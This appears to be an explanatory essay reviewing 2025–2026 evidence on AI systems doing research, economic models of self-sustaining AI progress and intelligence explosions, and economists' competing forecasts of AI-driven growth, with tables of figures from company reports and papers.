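This recalculation still takes the amount of computation needed as given. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating this amount was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that Kokotajlo, who praised her model, discarded the anchors and used his own estimates. The criticism may be right, but nobody can settle it yet. AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours, but they have not transformed the economy, which rules out the version of the brain comparison that requires the least computation. The other versions will remain untested until someone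 trains a transformative system and counts the operations it took.

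## 2025 and 2026: AI begins to do research

Cotra and Grace had to guess when AI would be able to do researchers' work, because in 2023 it could do very little of it. By late 2026 it could do a good deal of it, and companies and academics had begun to measure how much. The results vary greatly between kinds of research, mainly because some answers are much easier to check than others.

### Answers that are easy to check

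In Grace's 2023 survey, AI researchers expected a machine to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026. This Millennium Prize problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and had been open for roughly ninety years. The solution came more than twenty years earlier than the surveyed researchers expected.

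AI has also done well where a computer can score every attempt. In AlphaEvolve, a system from 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program. The system tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It produced improvements on several tasks in mathematics and computing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists similar successes in AI research. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. In another, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and outperformed the people they were compared with.

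The Tribune reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that runs the company's models for users, which cut the cost of running them by 20 percent. OpenAI can easily confirm a saving like this by measuring its costs before and after the change.

Cheap checks make even an unreliable AI useful. If an AI is right one time in ten and checking is cheap, 44 attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one correct answer. Without a check, the same AI produces a pile of answers of which nine in ten are wrong, and nobody knows which. Cheap checks also help in training, because a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on this kind of feedback, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

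### Agents inside AI companies

Only some of the work in AI research is easy to check. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished research tasks without help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

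The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Between August and October, they succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis tasks and 43 percent of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

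These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they do not mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose. A project also consists of a series of tasks. If a project needed five tasks in a row and an agent had a 46 percent chance of completing each, the agent would finish all five about 2 percent of the time unless a person repaired the failures.

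Even so, researchers used agents heavily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by late summer, OpenAI's research staff logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, up from less than one in June. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the company's newest model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

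That poll comes from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, which also describes where the researchers' ideas came from. Researchers on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

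Anthropic reports a similar rise. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Both companies are evaluating their own products, and they measure different things. Epoch AI has proposed a common measure, a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

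### Research without an answer key

The evidence is more mixed for the parts of AI research that need judgement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic compared its Claude models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. The models it released in 2025 beat the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. In other company tests the paper describes, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but usually failed at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that even GPT-6 failed at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

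Some developers have submitted whole papers written by AI to conferences. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three for a workshop at a major AI conference, and reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues think such successes prove little, because a developer can produce papers cheaply, submit many and report only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

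Kirgis and colleagues therefore tested whole projects in a different way. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for experiments, and web access. It could not find the answers online because nobody had published them. The researchers behind each paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

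They rejected both papers outright, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed research directions close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both finished with more than half of the credit unspent.

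Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, had nearly all the same failures.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also come out since. But the failures help explain why AI can solve a famous mathematical problem and still write a poor paper. A well-defined problem already has a standard for what counts as an answer, whereas in open-ended research, the researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would settle it, and when to abandon an approach. There is no score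 for those decisions, so making many attempts or training on successes helps less. Anthropic's comparison suggests that models are getting better at some research decisions, but those may be the ones that are easiest to score.

### When progress sustains its own acceleration

AI that does only part of the research may still speed up its own development. Good assumed that machines designing machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues work out the conditions under which AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power.

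Their basic model has two loops. One is the exponent φ from Jones's idea production function, applied here to methods of training AI. The other runs through the AI itself, because better methods produce a more capable model, which then helps to find better methods. The strength of a loop is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when methods become 1 percent more efficient. If a loop has two steps, their strengths multiply. Acceleration sustains itself if

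φ + *a* × *b* > 1

where *a* is the percentage rise in capability from a 1 percent gain in efficiency, and *b* is the percentage rise in the pace of improvement from a 1 percent gain in capability.

Suppose φ is 0.5, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4. The combined strength is 0.9, so methods keep improving but at a falling rate. If *b* rises to 0.6, the combined strength is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The table shows how long successive tenfold gains in efficiency would take if efficiency started out tripling every year, roughly its recent rate.

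| Combined strength | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 years | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.1 | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 1.5 | 1.2 years | 0.4 years | 0.12 years |

At a loop strength of 1.1, the acceleration would be hard to notice for several years, while at 1.5 the third tenfold gain would take about six weeks. So how far the loops exceed the threshold matters more at first than whether they pass it, and their strength can change along the way.

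### Nine percent where fifteen would do

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the real strength of the second loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Each time the computing power used for training has grown 2.7-fold, the index has risen by about 6.5 points, and they assumed that a 2.7-fold gain in the efficiency of methods does the same. They also estimated that efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year, so that a given percentage rise in effort has bought an equal percentage rise in efficiency. This makes the return to research effort about 1. Allowing for φ through that return, the condition becomes

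return to research effort × rise in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

With a return of 1, each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

They had no direct measurement of that gain, so they estimated it from a longer period. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers had by then reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The product in the condition is then about 0.6, well short of 1.

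The estimate could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, and a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 percent per point. Research also involves more than programming, so total research output rises by less than programming speed.

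The figure could also be too low for the latest models, because it is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the sixteen points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

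The threshold is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research effort in three areas of AI that range from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.9, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 8 percent, and the loop would already be slightly past it. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently been growing much faster than threefold a year without an equal gain in efficiency, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, judge that AI companies have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

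They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if AI did all AI research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else got in the way. At that pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

### More capable or just more numerous

AI can improve by becoming able to do a larger share of research tasks, or by doing more work per chip on tasks it can already do. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this difference is decisive, but a single number for capability obscures it. A standard model of ideas treats the two kinds of improvement as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computing students could match a brilliant researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead uses a model in which every research task is essential.

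Neither kind of improvement is then enough alone. If AI only gets cheaper to run, research is still limited by the tasks that people have to do. If AI only learns more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 from both kinds of improvement, and the lower return determines the pace.

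| Kind of improvement | Estimated return | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Work done per chip | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli estimated the first return from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. Both central estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency is only barely above it, and acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of his simulations. That share was 85 percent in the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and zero in the fifth with the slowest. Existing measurements of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent reflects that uncertainty more than the likelihood of acceleration. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

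Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for a loop to stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's share to zero, the total would only halve, and then the gains would stop. This would produce what they call a growth spurt, a period of real acceleration that ends when the other process uses most of the remaining computing power. There is also evidence that better methods work best in larger training runs. If so, improving the methods could stop helping while computing power stays fixed.

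Even if the loop kept going, it might improve only some abilities. AI might become vastly better at tasks with quick checks, such as making code run faster or proving theorems, but improve much less at tasks with slow or ambiguous results. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to speed up in these narrow abilities than in the broad ones that most of the economy uses. Kirgis's rejected papers and the Navier–Stokes result both fit that expectation.

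### Bottlenecks within research

Weak links also limit how much research as a whole could speed up, including research outside AI. Benjamin Jones, the economist who had told Davidson that weak links made growth of 30 percent very unlikely, quantified this limit in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it does, how good it is at them, and how well some tasks can make up for others. For the last of these, he used estimates from hundreds of scientific fields, where the median elasticity of substitution was about one half. Those estimates come from differences among human researchers, so they may not apply exactly to machines.

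About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than researchers' pay. If every task that machines already do became infinitely productive, but people still did all their present tasks, progress per dollar would rise by a factor of

1 / (2/3)^2 = 2.25

If AI could take over only half of those machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes, particle accelerators or buildings, the factor would be 1.44. Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The table gives the highest possible speed-up if machines were infinitely good at the tasks they do.

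| Share of researchers' present tasks that AI takes over | Highest speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 75 percent | 36 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |

Jones counted a tenfold speed-up as transformative, and AI would have to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks to make that possible. Beyond that point, extending AI to more tasks helps more than improving it at the tasks it already does. If AI did 60 percent of the tasks, it would have to become about 100 times as productive as it is now to reach the tenfold speed-up. If it did 80 percent, ten times would be enough.

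In economics, Jones's own subject, computers are already brilliant at a narrow task. His computer takes a minute to invert the table of numbers behind one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand. Economics has not sped up nearly as much, because economists still have to find good questions, obtain data and work out what the results mean.

The limit varies by field. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly every task is thinking, so a very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, experiments make up much of the work. AI research belongs somewhere between them, since its experiments run on computers but use chips that could otherwise run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues report that if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software improvements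 alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether the experiments must grow this way. Small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones, and better ways of making those predictions would reduce the need for chips.

### How long each round takes

Time is another resource that more intelligence cannot simply replace. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long it takes to go once round the feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that economists' models have overlooked it, because their equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery helped with the next one immediately. But a company has to train, test and deploy a new model before it can contribute.

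Ord's point changes the example in which infinitely many generations fit into two years because each machine designs its successor in half the time. If training and testing always take at least three months, the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months, 3 months and so on. If every round doubles the AI's capability, capability eventually grows 16-fold each year. That is extremely fast, but the rate no longer rises. If each round multiplied capability by more than the last, the rate would keep rising, but capability would still be finite at every date.

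Capability would reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrank towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit. Ord does not think anyone expects infinite capability, but the distinction affects how to interpret measurements of AI progress. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Economists' standard models would treat this as the start of an explosion that reaches infinity on a definite date. If the generation time is fixed, however, the same figures are compatible with growth that speeds up but never becomes infinite.

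The loops differ greatly in how long each cycle takes. Rewriting the instructions around a model takes seconds or minutes, designing a better training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to stop producing gains unless the slow ones also make progress. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, although companies can keep improving an existing model between runs.

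Ord thinks progress during an explosion might start at a steady rate set by human researchers, accelerate as AI took over their work, level off at a much higher rate once the rounds could not get any shorter, and finally slow as the technology approached its limits. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would help outsiders see how much acceleration was still possible.

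### Chips and the rest of the economy

The loops described so far run through software and assume a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek built a model that adds two more. AI can help design better chips, and it can produce goods and services whose sale pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the loops reinforce one another, so together they can sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone.

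Whether growth becomes explosive in their model depends on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each area of research, and the share of tasks that AI does in each part of the economy. Using estimates by Bloom and others, they found that AI would need to do only 13 percent of tasks for growth to become explosive, if the share were the same everywhere. Chip research matters most because its returns have diminished least. Automating a task there moves the economy about ten times as far toward that threshold as automating a task in producing final goods.

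The 13 percent figure depends on an elasticity of substitution of one, which means no task is a weak link. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the bottlenecks Jones describes, and that such bottlenecks are an important feature of AI. With weak links, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth fades unless AI keeps learning new tasks quickly. They found that fast enough automation could still outweigh this effect.

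Crossing the threshold need not lead to a sudden change either. If the loops are only just strong enough, growth could take many decades to become very fast. But in one illustrative calculation without bottlenecks, with software research and a small share of other work fully automated, modelled output becomes infinite within six years. That calculation treats improvement as continuous, so it also leaves out Ord's minimum time for each round.

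Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for its own research and development is already twice the 13 percent threshold. But the threshold applies when AI does the same share of the work everywhere, including in chip laboratories, factories and hospitals.

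## 2026: Disagreement over how much growth would follow

Tom Cunningham and Anton Korinek, two of the economists who had modelled how AI might accelerate its own progress, helped to organise a public statement about AI and the economy in July 2026. The other organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed the statement at its release, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000 two days later.

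The signers say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, with risks such as large-scale job losses and gains such as much higher living standards. They therefore argue that economists, policymakers and technology leaders should start now to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

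An economist can sign this statement without expecting a transformation, because "may" and "could" are true even of unlikely events. The signatures are good evidence that many economists take the possibility seriously, but little evidence of how likely they think it is. Axios attributed the breadth of the list to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who disagree about much of economics, both signed. So did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) noted.

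John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, mocked the demand for action. He accepted that AI "might have big effects", but thought policymakers would be acting before they understood what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. He did not dispute the claim about scale.

### From a tenth of a point to a doubling every year

The most surprising signer was Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. In 2024 he had estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the following decade. Productivity growth here means growth in output that extra workers and capital do not explain.

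Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* explains how he got such a small number. About a fifth of American work tasks are exposed to AI, and companies could profitably automate only about a quarter of those soon, which leaves about 5 percent of tasks. The gain is that share multiplied by the average saving per task, so for the gain to stay below 1 percent after ten years, the average saving has to be below about 20 percent.

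Others used larger inputs in similar calculations. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 points a year, while the bank Goldman Sachs projected about 1.5. People close to the AI industry have forecast much faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a brief on an article by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, lists several of these forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, wrote of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which the brief equates with growth of 100 percent a year.

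The table shows what each forecast would mean if it held for ten years. For the first three, it adds the forecast to ordinary growth of 2 percent.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Size of the economy after ten years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2 percent | 1.22 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | under 2.1 percent | under 1.23 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2.7 percent | 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5 percent | 1.4 |
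| Amodei | 10 to 15 percent | 2.6 to 4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30 percent | 14 |
| Douglas | 100 percent | about 1,000 |

Acemoglu has since shifted his view a little. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that the acceleration of AI in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him, and that AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years. That is about twice the share in his 2024 estimate, though automating a task that AI can do is not always profitable. He said this would cause huge disruption. But he still thought it unrealistic that AI agents would do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a prediction he attributed to Amodei. He signed mainly because he thinks the industry is trying to replace people when it should be helping them do more.

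### How much of past growth came from automation

Charles Jones, in whose 1995 theory growth depends on the number of researchers, also expects AI to transform the economy, but slowly. He and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to measure the effects of earlier automation before forecasting those of AI.

Nobody publishes statistics on which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry that a person could in principle do, and to estimate how far companies had automated each one at different dates. For American private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

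They then split productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else unrelated to automation. From 1950 to 2023 it was about −0.1 percent a year. The paper suggests that a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay than a graduate of 1950. Over the same period, capital's share of income averaged 0.35, and machines improved 3.6 points a year faster than people. Multiplying these two numbers and adding the baseline gives about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the official figure.

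In this account, switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing by itself, because a company makes the switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti imagined that companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Productivity growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered, and capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost nothing instead of 42 percent.

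The 87 percent estimate is fragile. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, put automation's share of past economic growth at "around half", while the 87 percent comes from a draft dated the following month. The estimate also assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At 0.1 the share falls to 57 percent, and at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The most serious concern is that if companies automated tasks at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation accounts for almost none of past growth.

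The low elasticity has better support. Economists who estimate how easily capital replaces labour usually get values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the value for single tasks should be lower still, because those estimates include the effect of companies automating more tasks. Spending on computers also fits a low elasticity. Computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to about 3 percent now, although they have become vastly more powerful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

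With an elasticity this low, even perfect AI adds little to output while it covers only part of the economy. Software is about 2 percent of American output, so making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by 2 percent at most. Making half of all paid work free and unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth. At an elasticity of three quarters, the same change would more than triple output. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured in an economy with capable AI.

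### Two futures from one model

Jones and Tonetti then modeled a feedback loop in which better machines raise output, some of that output pays for research, and research produces better machines that can take over more tasks. They ran the model with two settings.

In the first scenario, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite in about 2060. Updated slides from May 2026 put growth in 2040 at 13 percent.

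Jones and Tonetti regard these as two extremes and think the future probably lies between them. The fast one already looks too fast, since it starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about double the actual rate. It is also easy to check, because growth in it would exceed 6 percent within four years.

The slow simulation is less reassuring than it looks. What decides its long-run path is the strength of the whole loop from ideas to machines to output and back to ideas. If the strength *S* is below 1 and population grows at a rate *n*, growth eventually settles at

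*S* × *n* / (1 − *S*)

The historical setting gives an *S* of 0.95. With population growing at 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 0.95 × 1 / 0.05, or 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. An *S* of 0.9 would give 9 percent and an *S* of 0.8 would give 4 percent, so small errors in measuring the past make a large difference to the predicted long-run rate. If population stopped growing, as demographers expect it to this century, the formula would give no long-run growth. The computer setting gives an *S* of about 2, at which growth has no steady rate and becomes explosive.

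They also ran each setting in three versions: machines eventually do every task, people always keep a few percent of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow setting, the three versions are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, and falls back to about 0.5 percent a year if some essential tasks always need people.

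### Whether the past is a guide

One reply is that earlier machines could each do one thing, whereas AI may soon be able to do almost anything. Bayesian Investor argues that the data Jones and Tonetti rely on, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the change. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade. From then on, the weak links would be things like energy supply rather than human labour, and the low elasticity of substitution between tasks would no longer matter much. On these assumptions, growth reaches at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

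This disagreement is almost entirely about dates. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes once machines can do every essential task, but they expect people to keep doing jobs like rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient through the night for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 machines will do whichever of those jobs matter for growth, citing two demonstrations of robot dexterity and the increasing length of the software tasks AI can complete. The step from software to wiring and nursing is the weakest part of the argument, because a robot has to work in the physical world, where practice is slow and mistakes are expensive.

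Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticised an earlier draft on different grounds. He wrote that the model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier. New ideas in the model improve every task at once, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model has no separate loop by which AI improves AI. It also has no digital workers, which investors could add as they now add machines, directly easing the shortage of human labour.

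The points about AI's own loop and digital workers are fair criticisms of a model of AI. The point about research aimed at bottlenecks is weaker, because companies have always had good reasons to work on their bottlenecks, and the historical record already includes their successes and failures. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

### Three scenarios for 2030

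Jones also worked with Korinek and other colleagues on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which models only the next few years. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, and Korinek works there while on leave from the University of Virginia. The paper attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios, which are meant to show what different beliefs about AI would imply for the American economy by the start of 2030.

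The main calculation is a multiplication, much like Acemoglu's:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work done with AI × gain on that work

The share of work done with AI is the share of workers' tasks that AI could reach, multiplied by how often people use it when it could help. An estimate based on usage data puts these at about 14 percent and 10 percent in mid-2026, so about 1.4 percent of all work was done with AI. The scenarios differ in how far and how fast each number rises.

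| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| All work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of it that AI does without a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
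| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In the extreme scenario, multiplying labour's share of 0.6 by the share of work, 0.3, and a log gain of 0.8 implies that productivity rises by about 14 percent. The full model gives 13.4 percent. Output rises by more because higher returns attract investment, which leaves the stock of machines and computers 56 percent larger than it would have been.

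| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | – | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Workers' share of income | 60 percent | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |
| Wages in office and professional jobs compared with no AI | – | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
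| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | – | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment among office and professional workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |

The extreme scenario is close to Amodei's forecast, but its growth would not necessarily last. Much of it comes from AI spreading from 1.4 percent of work to 30 percent in three and a half years, which can happen only once. To keep growing at 15 percent, the economy would need AI to keep improving at the work it already did or to move into physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out robots.

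Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Ordinary growth figures in 2026 are therefore compatible with all three.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections from the economists who read an early draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all.

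Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. But opinions varied widely, with 39 percent expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40 percent saying it never would.

### Where the models part

In one of the two models that Jones worked on, growth could be 15 percent in 2030, while the other predicts 2.5 percent in 2075. Part of the difference is the pace of automation. The table compares the models by the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The last three rows are calculated from the scenarios' assumptions and count only automation by AI.

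| Case | Human tasks automated per year |
|---|---|
| American business, 1950–2023 | 1.7 percent |
| American computer industry, 1987–2017 | 4.2 percent |
| Modest scenario, 2026–2030 | 0.4 percent |
| Substantial scenario, 2026–2030 | 2.4 percent |
| Extreme scenario, 2026–2030 | 8.6 percent |

The extreme scenario requires automation at five times the historical pace, and twice the pace of the fastest industry that Jones and Tonetti measured. But in the substantial scenario, automation is only moderately faster than it has been historically and growth still more than doubles, so the pace of automation cannot be the whole explanation.

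Most of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about the moment of adoption. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine replaces a worker when it is barely cheaper, so the benefit starts at zero and builds up over decades. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI makes a task 35 to 123 percent more productive as soon as people use it. Their assumption fits a technology that improves in jumps, because companies save a lot at once if a new model can suddenly do a task for a small fraction of a worker's wage. Field trials of AI at work support gains towards the lower end of that range. A higher elasticity, 0.5 instead of 0.3, adds to the difference.

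Automated research, which dominated the debate about an intelligence explosion, hardly matters in these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Research spending rises with output, by about a third, which would eventually make the stock about 10 percent larger, but only after decades. The model also leaves out any path from research to further automation, so it cannot produce an intelligence explosion, and Korinek and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound. The model can reflect AI companies speeding up their own progress only by assuming that AI improves quickly.

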